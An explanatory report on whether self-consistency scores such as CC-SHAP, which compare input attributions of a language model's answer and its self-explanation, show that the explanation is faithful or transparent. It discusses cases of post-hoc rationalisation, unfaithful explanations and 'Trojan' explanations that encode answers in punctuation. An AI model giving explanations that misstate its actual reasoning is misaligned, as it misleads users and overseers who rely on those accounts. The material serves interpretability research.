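# Whether self-consistent explanations show that a language model's reasoning is transparent to humans

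## What do self-consistent, faithful and transparent mean?

A large language model can explain its own answers when asked. It writes this text, which researchers call a self-explanation, the same way it wrote the answer, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that its everyday language often gives readers a strong impression of transparency, which makes self-explanations attractive in settings such as clinical decision support. The impression may be wrong, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. One proposed check is to measure whether the explanation depended on the same parts of the input as the answer did, which is one form of what researchers call self-consistency.

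In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, a multiple-choice question about sails, and the model picked "windy". They then sampled several explanations of that choice and estimated how strongly each word of the question had influenced the answer and each explanation. "Sails" and "windy" had the most influence on the answer. The best-matching explanation, which said that wind fills sails, had the same emphasis, while in the worst-matching one the emphasis moved to "calm seas". Even the best match was weak. Its rank correlation with the answer was 0.25, compared with 0.08 for the worst, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the words.

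The match for the first explanation supports the claim that much the same words in the question made both the answer and the explanation more likely. To conclude that the model picked "windy" because it worked out that wind fills sails, we need several more assumptions, and the literature uses the terms for those assumptions loosely.

### Explanations after the answer and before it

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce that answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a toy example in which the user asks what 3! equals, the model replies 6, the user asks why, and the model writes out 1x2x3. In a chain of thought, the model writes the multiplication first and the answer last. The multiplication can then be part of the computation that produces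 the answer, because the model takes its earlier words as input.

Whether the chain of thought was part of the computation is a separate question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave two-option questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the model's eventual answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored 0.988 or higher on questions about anachronisms and social norms. It scored 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task in which writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. The chain of thought therefore seems to help determine the answer on some tasks and mostly to accompany an already determined answer on others.

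*FaithCoT-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, counts a chain of thought as post-hoc reasoning when its steps rationalise a predetermined answer. This is a causal claim, so it needs experimental evidence. The term "post-hoc explanation" means only that the explanation comes after the answer in the text, which anyone can check by reading it.

### What an input attribution is

An input attribution gives each input token a number that estimates how much that token raised or lowered the probability of some output. The most direct way to get one is to hide a word and measure how the output's probability changes. If hiding "sails" makes the answer "windy" much less likely, "sails" receives a large positive number. A word whose removal makes the answer more likely receives a negative number, and a word that makes no difference receives zero.

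Hiding one word at a time is crude because words act together. For example, two words may each be dispensable as long as the other remains. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. The number of subsets doubles with every added word, so in practice researchers sample some of them. Other methods use gradients instead of deleting words. Gradients describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token. Admoni and colleagues conclude from their experiments that different attribution methods capture different notions of relevance, so the choice of method matters.

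An explanation is also an output, so it has its own attributions. These estimate which input words made the explanation likely, and those may differ from the words the explanation cites as reasons. For example, the word "sails" in the input may contribute most to the probability of an explanation about wind that never mentions sails.

### Three uses of "self-consistency"

In its best-known use, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022), "self-consistency" means sampling many chains of thought for one question and keeping the most common final answer. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes this as effectively a majority vote. This report does not use the term in that sense.

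Output-level self-consistency means that a model's answers and explanations still fit together after somebody edits the input or the reasoning text. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate it with a toy version of a test by Atanasova and colleagues. The tester asks the model whether "3! = 2x3" follows from "3! = 1x2x3", and it correctly answers yes. The tester then inserts "one times" before "2x3", which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The model switches its answer to "neutral" and gives an explanation that never mentions the inserted words. It fails the test because the edit evidently changed its answer and the explanation leaves this out.

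Tests of this sort are often called faithfulness tests. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), for instance, scores an explanation as faithful or unfaithful by whether it is behaviourally consistent with the model's prediction under a counterfactual change. Parcalabescu and Frank object to the name because such tests only compare outputs with each other and don't examine how the model produced them. Their results for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, support this objection. On 100 inference problems, GPT-2 passed every time when the testers added a biasing hint to the prompt and failed every time when they added a mistake to its chain of thought. It got both scores because its output hardly changes in response to edits, so the scores give little information about its explanations.

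Attribution agreement, the kind of self-consistency in the sails example, is the similarity between the input attributions of the answer and those of the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested an early form of it in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They described it as a check that a faithful explanation must pass, but did not claim that passing was sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank later built CC-SHAP, a continuous score based on Shapley values. They think it comes closer to the model's inner workings than tests that compare only outputs, because it estimates which parts of the input influenced each output. They still class it as a measure of self-consistency and say explicitly that it does not measure faithfulness.

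### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this work cites the definition of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. A system trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but that training does not make them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

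Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood that reasoning they would not need the explanation. They can only report whether the explanation sounds right to them, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because when a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to give the reasoning that led to it, even if that reasoning looks bad.

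They are also wary of judging explanations by how well users perform with them. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

The definition is clear enough to expose such cases, but it leaves open what a "reasoning process" is and how closely an explanation must match it. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. They also point out that attributions can be faithful only under certain conditions. Attribution methods often assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others,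 which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order when the explanations score or select parts of the input. Two such measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the model's prediction stays the same when only the selected words are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the prediction weakens when those words are deleted. If a film review contains both "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that selects only "dull" will do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues take faithfulness to be a shared requirement that is not fully specified, so anyone who measures it has to justify the details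 for the case at hand. Free-text explanations probably make this harder, because the evaluator must first decide what a sentence claims about the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps a reader better predict the model's answers to similar questions. This rival definition doesn't refer to the model's inner processes. The paper's example is two patients whose records differ only in age. If the model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

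This definition has the great advantage that it can be tested by changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example does not refute it, because the observer has to predict the model, not just work well with its help. But an explanation can help an observer predict a model without accurately describing the model's process. If cholesterol rises with age in a population, an explanation that cites cholesterol would help an observer predict a model that used only age, at least for most patients. It seems better to use "faithful" only for accuracy about the process and to count prediction as part of what a human reader needs.

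### Transparency to humans

Transparency to humans is a further requirement. A person must be able to learn from the explanation how the model reached its answer and what it would do if the input were different. The second ability is called simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness to the person who receives the explanation.

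A model can be transparent without behaving sensibly. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, describes a hypothetical model that reports refusing a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, because the model would refuse harmless requests that contain the word and allow dangerous ones that don't. But if the report is accurate, a reader can tell exactly which requests the model will refuse.

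The definition refers to a person because only studies with people can show whether a human reader would find the useful information in an explanation and draw the right conclusion from it. In many recent studies, including the work of Mayne and colleagues, another language model does the predicting. Those studies can show that the explanation contains useful information, but not whether a person would use it correctly.

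### From agreement to transparency in two steps

Inferring transparency from self-consistency takes two steps. The first concludes that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer, because the explanation and the answer depended on the same words (attribution agreement). The second concludes that a person who reads a faithful explanation knows how the model reasons. Either step can fail even if the other holds.

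In the sails example, the model's answer and explanation could agree without the explanation being faithful. The model might have picked "windy" because the word often occurs near "sails" in its training text, and then written an explanation about physics under the influence of the same two words. The attributions would match, but the explanation would give a false account of the model's reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank allow for a more extreme case, in which the parts of the network that produce the answer share no parameters with those that produce the explanation.

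An explanation can be faithful without helping a reader understand the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which one component selects some words of a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. But the selecting component could determine the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by choosing commas for one class and full stops for another. The reader would then wrongly assume that the meaning of the selected words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

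They checked whether existing systems left room for such codes by training a separate classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words. For one system on film reviews, the classifier predicted the decision 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the positions, but faithfulness in the accepted sense had not ruled it out. In their view, people assume an intention behind the causal steps in any explanation, such as "it summarised the text and then decided", and a faithful explanation misleads readers when the model's behaviour does not fit that intention.

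The second step can also fail for a more ordinary reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that an explanation may track the model's decision process correctly and still be too technical or opaque for the people who have to act on it.

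## How is agreement with input attributions measured, and why might it show transparency?

The idea of testing free-text explanations by attribution agreement comes from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith trained T5-Base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, on questions with human-written explanations, so that it produced an answer and an explanation in one output. One dataset, CoS-E, has commonsense questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends ("have fun", "tasty" or "indigestion"). The other, E-SNLI, has pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

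Wiegreffe and colleagues began with a pipeline, a design that seems to guarantee faithfulness. One model writes an explanation and another picks the answer from the explanation alone, so the answer can't depend on anything in the question that the explanation leaves out. But a good free-text explanation usually adds to the question rather than replacing it. Even with human-written explanations, letting the answering model also read the question raised its accuracy from 85% to 90% on one version of CoS-E and from 69% to 81% on another. They therefore turned to a single model that produces both the explanation and the answer. Nothing in that design ensures that the two are connected, so they needed a way to check.

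### Two early checks on T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues called one check robustness equivalence. If connected mechanisms produce the answer and the explanation, noise in the input should damage both at about the same point. They added random noise to the numbers that represent each input token and increased its variance in steps. They counted how many answers changed, and scored the explanations by how much they helped a separate model find the correct answer. On CoS-E, both the answers and the explanations withstood noise with a variance of up to 15 but had broken down by 20. For the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a reasonable explanation up to 15. At 20, it produced no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

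This seems like weak evidence of a connection. The noise enters the part of the network that processes the input for both outputs, so enough noise will ruin both even if they rely on different words.

The other check, feature importance agreement, is the direct predecessor of CC-SHAP. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank the input tokens by how much they mattered for the explanation, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model on the reduced inputs and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell further than when they hid the same number of random tokens, though less than when they hid the tokens that mattered most for the answer. Hiding the tokens that mattered most for the answer also made the explanations worse than hiding random tokens did.

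Beating a random choice of words is a weak test, however, because almost any sensible use of the hamburger question would favour "hamburger" and "friends" over "while" and "are". Parcalabescu and Frank are surprised that the T5 explanations passed, and suspect that loosely defined thresholds and poorly motivated design choices contributed.

Wiegreffe and colleagues worried that a large model trained both to answer questions and to imitate human explanations could learn to do each well without sharing any information between the two tasks. Its explanations would then be faithful only by accident. Passing both checks is evidence against this failure, but it doesn't show that the explanation correctly describes whatever the two outputs share, so they considered the conditions necessary but not sufficient.

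### From Shapley values to a score

Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a graded score for each individual explanation, and CC-SHAP provides one without any retraining. It starts from the Shapley value of each input token, which in its standard form is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the number of input tokens and S is a set of tokens that does not include token j. The term val(S) is the model's prediction when it sees only the tokens in S, for instance the probability it gives to the next output token. The square bracket is therefore the change in that probability when token j joins the set. The fraction is a weight that makes every set size count equally. (Parcalabescu and Frank print the formula without a factor of 1/N, but this makes no difference to the final score because it cancels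 in the next step.)

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.2 when two words are both hidden, and 0.8 when either or both are visible. Removing one word from the full input changes nothing, so a method that hides one word at a time would give both words zero. The Shapley value averages the change when a word is added on its own, which is 0.6, and the change when the other word is already there, which is 0. Each word gets 0.3, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

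Shapley values always add up in this way. They also give zero to a token that has no effect, and equal values to tokens with equal effects. Parcalabescu and Frank prefer them to the alternatives partly because of these guarantees. Adversarial inputs can mislead gradient methods, and researchers dispute whether attention weights indicate importance at all.

Because the exact calculation is impractical, Parcalabescu and Frank randomly sample 2p + 1 subsets for p tokens. For a 20-token question, that is 41 of more than a million possible subsets. The guarantees apply to exact values, so they hold only approximately for these estimates. Still, when Parcalabescu and Frank ran the measure three times on one task with seven models, the average scores barely changed.

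The next step is normalisation. The size of a Shapley value depends on how probable the output token was to begin with, so raw values for different output tokens aren't comparable. For each output token t, CC-SHAP divides every input token's value by the sum of all the absolute values:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i^t|}$$

The result is a contribution ratio between −1 and 1, which is the input token's signed share of the total influence on that output token. The model writes its explanation in response to extra text, such as "why?", but the comparison covers only the tokens of the original question.

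An explanation has many tokens and so produces many sets of ratios. CC-SHAP averages them into a single number for each input token:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

where T is the number of output tokens. Because normalisation comes before averaging, every word of the explanation counts equally. In "because wind fills sails", the word "because" has as much weight as "wind", even if the question had almost no influence on it. Parcalabescu and Frank noticed an extreme version of this problem, in which normalisation inflates tiny values into large ratios, and they added a check to catch the few cases where it happens.

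Finally, CC-SHAP takes the cosine similarity between the averaged ratios for the answer, $c^A$, and those for the explanation, $c^E$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\, c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^A)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}$$

### A worked example

Suppose a question has three tokens, and their Shapley values for the answer are 0.24, 0.12 and −0.04. The absolute values add up to 0.40, and dividing each Shapley value by this total gives the ratios (0.6, 0.3, −0.1). The first token raised the answer's probability the most, and the third lowered it slightly.

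Now suppose the explanation has two tokens, with ratios (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). To get the score, multiply the answer's ratios by the explanation's, token by token, and add up the results:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × 0.1 = 0.41

The geometric lengths of the two lists are √0.46 ≈ 0.678 and √0.42 ≈ 0.648. Dividing 0.41 by their product gives a score of about 0.93. The third token worked against the answer and in favour of the explanation, but its influence is so small that this reversal barely changes the score.

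A score of 1 means that the two outputs depend on the parts of the input in the same proportions, and −1 means that they depend on them in exactly opposite ways. Parcalabescu and Frank treat 0 as no self-consistency. This reading of 0 works best when each output has both positive and negative contributions, because two lists of positive ratios can never score below zero, however different they are.

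Real scores are far below 0.93. Parcalabescu and Frank report averages between −0.37 and 0.35 for their models and tasks, and their tables mark anything from 0.10 upwards as high. "High self-consistency" in this literature therefore usually means a weak resemblance. Parcalabescu and Frank give no threshold for calling an explanation faithful, and they say it is unclear how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation could differ before one should stop calling the explanation faithful.

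### The version for chains of thought

The comparison is less straightforward for a chain of thought, because the answer comes last. In Parcalabescu and Frank's examples, the answer ratios appear to come from a separate run in which the model answers directly, while the explanation ratios come from the step-by-step text it writes under a longer prompt. The score therefore compares the reasoning with an answer the model gave without that reasoning.

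The two runs can end in different answers. One example in the paper asks which of two sentences is against common sense: that lobsters live in the ocean, or that they live in the mountains. GPT-2 picked the mountains when it answered directly. When it answered step by step, it wrote repeated questions such as "What is the problem?" and then picked the ocean. This pair of runs scored 0.43. A chat version of Mistral reasoned sensibly that lobsters are marine animals, picked the mountains both times, and scored 0.05. A single example is weak evidence about averages, but here the score did not depend on whether the text gave a reason.

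Comparing the reasoning with a direct answer also makes low scores hard to interpret. If writing out the steps helps a model, it presumably changes how the model uses the question. A low score would then be a sign that the reasoning affected how the model reached its answer.

Computing attributions for the final answer instead, after the reasoning, would miss much of the question's influence, which has by then passed into the reasoning text. Once a model has written that 3! is 1x2x3, for example, the answer 6 may depend mostly on those digits and hardly at all on the question. Measuring the question's full influence would require tracing it through the reasoning text.

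### Comparing ranks

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, which also contains the sails example, replaced cosine similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. The method ranks the input tokens by their attributions, from lowest to highest, once for the answer and once for the explanation. With m tokens, and with $d_i$ as the difference between token i's two ranks, the score is

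$$CC_{Sp} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Three invented cases show how the two measures come apart:

| Ratios for the answer | Ratios for the explanation | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.6, −0.1) | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | 0.68 | 1.0 |

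The top row is the worked example, where the tokens are in the same order in both lists. In the middle row, the two main tokens swap places, which lowers the score far more on the rank measure. In the bottom row, the answer depended almost entirely on one token and the explanation depended on all three about equally, but the rank correlation is perfect because the order happens to match.

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation to cosine similarity because it distinguishes more clearly between explanations. They sampled five explanations for each answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On rank correlation, the best explanations averaged 0.318 and the worst 0.051, compared with 0.087 and 0.077 on cosine similarity.

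I would not read too much into the wider gap on ranks, or into the phrase "separates better", because random error in the attributions would also spread out the five scores and widen the gap between the best and the worst. Rank correlation is especially sensitive to such error because it gives the order of words with almost no influence as much weight as the order of influential words.

They also computed the attributions with LIME instead of Shapley values. LIME takes less computation: it hides random sets of words (here, 500 per example) and fits a simple linear model to the effects. They applied it to the log-probability of the whole explanation at once, so the words of the explanation that depend most on the question carry the most weight. CC-SHAP gives every word the same weight, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

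### Cost and reach

CC-SHAP is slow because the model has to run many times with different tokens hidden. Parcalabescu and Frank report that it takes about four minutes per example. Some edit-based tests need only two runs, although one that uses a helper model to paraphrase the chain of thought takes about three minutes. Admoni and colleagues scored more than 116,000 explanations, which would have taken over 300 days at four minutes each.

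Computing the measure also requires the model's output probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore tested 11 open models from the LLaMA 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families, the largest with 40 billion parameters, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. They could neither detect nor rule out an effect of model size within that range, so their results give little guidance about larger models.

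A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no application of CC-SHAP to larger models or to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. The search was not exhaustive, so such work may exist. Researchers who study these models seem to prefer other tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) lists several, including corrupting individual reasoning steps, checking whether a model discloses that it used a hint, and removing a reasoning step from the model's weights. It also cites an evaluation by Young (2026) of 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats the faithfulness of a chain of thought as a form of self-consistency. Its test changes the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model behaves as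 the reasoning implies. None of these methods requires input attributions.

Besides the computation it requires, CC-SHAP probably has another problem with reasoning models. Their chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and may include plans, calculations, false starts and corrections. CC-SHAP would average all of these into one number per input token, and that average probably wouldn't describe any particular step.

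### The argument from agreement

No single paper sets out the full argument from attribution agreement to transparency. In its strongest form, it would go roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the process that led from the input to the answer.
2. A model can write such explanations reliably only if it draws on whatever drove the answer. Otherwise an accurate explanation would be a matter of luck.
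3. Whatever drove the answer depended on some input tokens more than on others. An explanation that draws on it should depend on the same tokens to a similar degree.
4. Input attributions estimate these dependences well enough for a comparison.
5. Faithful explanations should therefore show high agreement, and low agreement is a warning.
6. Unfaithful explanations will often show low agreement, because a model that makes up a reason will tend to draw on other parts of the input.
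7. High agreement is therefore evidence of faithfulness, and a person who reads a faithful explanation can learn how the model reasons.

Parcalabescu and Frank endorse the argument as far as the fifth point. They hold that similar input contributions are necessary for a faithful explanation, and they present CC-SHAP as a further step towards measuring faithfulness, though they consider the search for a true measure unfinished. They also write that CC-SHAP offers transparency about how inputs influence the model, but this describes what a researcher learns from the attributions, not whether the explanation itself is transparent to its reader.

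Admoni and colleagues go slightly further. They accept that self-consistency is not equivalent to faithfulness, but describe it as a practical proxy and suggest that improving it leads to more trustworthy models. Other papers do not distinguish between the two. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) says that faithfulness is "also viewed as the model's self-consistency between the prediction and explanation", and cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue against equating them.

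### What supports it

Treating divergence as a warning has some practical appeal. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, studied four models with 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. They added up the Shapley values of the text and of the image separately. Text accounted for at least 85% of the total influence when the models answered, but its share fell by between 1 and 30 percentage points when they explained their answers, so the image mattered more. A person who reads an explanation full of visual detail will probably assume that the model relied heavily on the picture to answer, but these attributions suggest that it relied mostly on the text.

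Part of the shift may occur even if the explanation is true, because a model needs the image to word a description of a scene but may not need it to choose between two captions. Text-only models have the same problem, since an explanation is longer than an answer and some of its words will depend on the question differently than the answer does. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to investigate an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

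Another advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require anyone to design an edit or judge its effects, as counterfactual edit tests do. In one such test, "one times" was inserted before "2x3". The more insertions the tester tries, the more likely the model is to fail. The inserted words may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's dependence to other parts of the input, and then it is unclear what the explanation should mention.

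Even checking whether the explanation mentions the inserted words can go wrong. In one example that Parcalabescu and Frank print, inserting "offensively" into a sentence about lobsters in the ocean reversed Mistral's answer. The test recorded a pass on the grounds that the explanation mentioned the insertion, but the printed explanation does not contain the word.

CC-SHAP avoids these problems because it needs no specially written insertions and no judgement about what an explanation means. Calling it "edit-free" is slightly misleading, though, since it hides parts of the input to estimate the Shapley values. It also doesn't need correct answers or human ratings, both of which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as tests of faithfulness. It can show which input tokens caused a low score, and therefore where the answer and the explanation diverge.

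These advantages over the edit-based tests make the measure easier to apply, but how strongly a high score suggests that an explanation is faithful depends on how often unfaithful explanations also score high. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful and that 90% of the faithful ones score high. A high score then raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 82% if 20% of the unfaithful ones also score high, but only to 53% if 80% of them do.

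Low scores remain more informative than high ones. With the same invented figures, a low score reduces the probability of faithfulness to 11% in the first case and to 33% in the second. It is therefore consistent to treat disagreement as a warning without treating agreement as proof. The necessary condition that Parcalabescu and Frank defend applies only to faithful explanations. The argument for transparency also requires unfaithful explanations to disagree with the attributions most of the time, which the definition of CC-SHAP does not guarantee.

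## Can an explanation agree with the attributions and still misdescribe the reasoning?

An explanation can agree with the attributions and still misdescribe the reasoning in several ways. Most objections to the argument from agreement are theoretical. They show that a false explanation can score highly, but not how often this happens. Experiments bear on only some of the objections.

### Opposite claims about the same word

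The CC-SHAP calculation doesn't use the meaning of an explanation. Suppose a model judges a film review to be negative because it contains the word "dull". When a user asks why, the model could write "because the review says dull" or "the word dull played no part". Only the first explanation is true. But the model would be unlikely to write either sentence if "dull" were not in the review, so the word would have a large positive attribution for both, even the denial.

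CC-SHAP scores were stable across repeated runs. Parcalabescu and Frank explain that the models wrote different explanations in each run, which changed the results of the edit-based tests considerably, but the input contributions stayed "almost equal". They count this as robustness, which is fair if the new explanations gave the same reason in other words. If the explanations gave different reasons, the stability is a defect, because a measure of faithfulness should score a true reason above a false one. We can't tell from the stable scores which of these happened.

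Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address the question more directly in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They prepared two versions of a model by adding different false facts to its prompt. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", one version might be told that the capital is Berlin and the other that it is London. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. On fact-checking questions of this kind, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher in 55% of pairs for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and in 54% for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion, compared with 50% expected by chance.

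The models had the information needed to do much better. To check that the added facts had taken effect, Zaman and Srivastava looked at which explanation in each pair the model gave a higher probability, and on this task it was nearly always the faithful one. The attributions to the question reflect very little of that preference, perhaps because neither "Berlin" nor "London" appears in the question. The explanations were synthetic, so the result may not hold exactly for explanations that models write themselves.

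CC-SHAP leaves out the meaning of an explanation by design, so that researchers don't have to interpret it, which is an unreliable step. It seems reasonable to use attributions to check that an explanation draws on the right material, and a separate test to check its claims about that material. But under this approach, agreement between the attributions is no longer enough to conclude that the explanation is faithful.

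### Different rules with identical attributions

Attributions estimate which inputs mattered, and an explanation usually also claims something about how they mattered. Suppose a model reads that Mira is a student and a local resident, and answers that she can enter a museum for free. One model might apply the rule that visitors must be students AND residents. Another might apply the rule that they must be students OR residents. Write 1 for free entry and 0 for no free entry, and suppose that both models output 0 when both facts are hidden:

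| Facts the model sees | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Student only | 0 | 1 |
| Resident only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each fact | ½ | ½ |

In the AND model, "student" and "resident" each add 0 when they come first and 1 when they come second, which averages to ½. In the OR model, each adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so the average is also ½.

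The attributions are therefore identical, but the models behave differently when one fact changes. If Mira moves to another town, only the AND model charges her. The explanation "she gets in free because visitors must be both students and residents" is false for the OR model, yet it could have attributions of ½ and ½ and a perfect score.

More accurate estimates would not resolve the ambiguity, because it follows from two of the properties that make Shapley values attractive. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) calls these symmetry (equal values for equal effects) and efficiency (values that add up to the total change). In both cases, the two facts have interchangeable roles and the total change is 1, so any method that satisfies both axioms must give each fact ½. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) states more generally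 that the Shapley value divides the effect of each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it.

Redundant words in ordinary text also form an OR. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the example of the two adjectives in "This movie is boring and disappointing". A person who learned from the attributions that both words mattered might wrongly expect the model's verdict to change if one were deleted.

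A natural fix is to measure interactions as well. For two inputs, the interaction is the output with both visible, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND model and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR model, so the sign distinguishes them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies or redundancies, and describes extended versions that add interactions among groups of up to n inputs. In principle, a successor to CC-SHAP could compare the interactions behind an answer with those behind its explanation.

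Measuring the interactions between tokens would take a lot of computation, since a question with 20 tokens has 190 pairs and over a million subsets. Measuring only pairs may also miss some interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) shows that a standard interaction index is zero for every pair of inputs under a majority rule, although the inputs clearly interact. With three inputs, for example, the output is 1 if at least two are present. When the third input is absent, the other two behave like an AND, with an interaction of 1. When it is present, they behave like an OR, with an interaction of −1. The index averages these two values to zero.

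### Words that would matter to any text

The words "hamburger" and "friends" would probably have a strong influence on almost any text about the hamburger question, including a summary, a translation or a joke. An explanation could therefore agree with the answer only because both are about the same question.

To rule out agreement that comes only from the shared topic, a study needs a control text. Researchers could ask the model to summarise the question without answering it, then compare the summary's attributions with the answer's in the same way. If an explanation scores 0.30 and the summary scores 0.05, most of the agreement comes from explaining the answer, but if the summary scores 0.28, almost all of it comes from the topic. A better control might be an argument for an option the model rejected, because it would have the same subject and style as the real explanation but could not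 be the model's reason for its answer.

No published study seems to have scored a summary in this way, although a brief search could easily have missed one. The closest design is in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), though it studies continuations rather than explanations. It measures how similar the attributions of nearby tokens are in text written by a small Qwen model, and compares them with random continuations of the same opening. This separates similarity due to the opening from similarity due to other causes.

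*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) examines whether explanations that name important parts of the input help to predict a Llama model's behaviour. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution improved exact-match accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. Naming a random sentence improved it by 4.5 points, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from naming any sentence. Explanations that named single tokens did poorly whether the tokens were important or random. CC-SHAP scores have no comparable random baseline, so nobody knows how much to subtract from them.

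Some of Admoni and colleagues' results are consistent with the topic accounting for much of the agreement. They scored five explanations per question with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For the larger Llama model on commonsense questions, the worst of the five had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the answer, compared with 0.49 for the best. Their cosine scores also had a narrow spread, and explanations of wrong answers scored about the same as explanations of right ones, with differences of at most 0.011. But these results would also be expected if most of the explanations were about equally faithful, since a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. With LIME, another attribution method, the worst explanations averaged only 0.05 on the same questions, which suggests that any agreement common to all the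 explanations depends heavily on the method.

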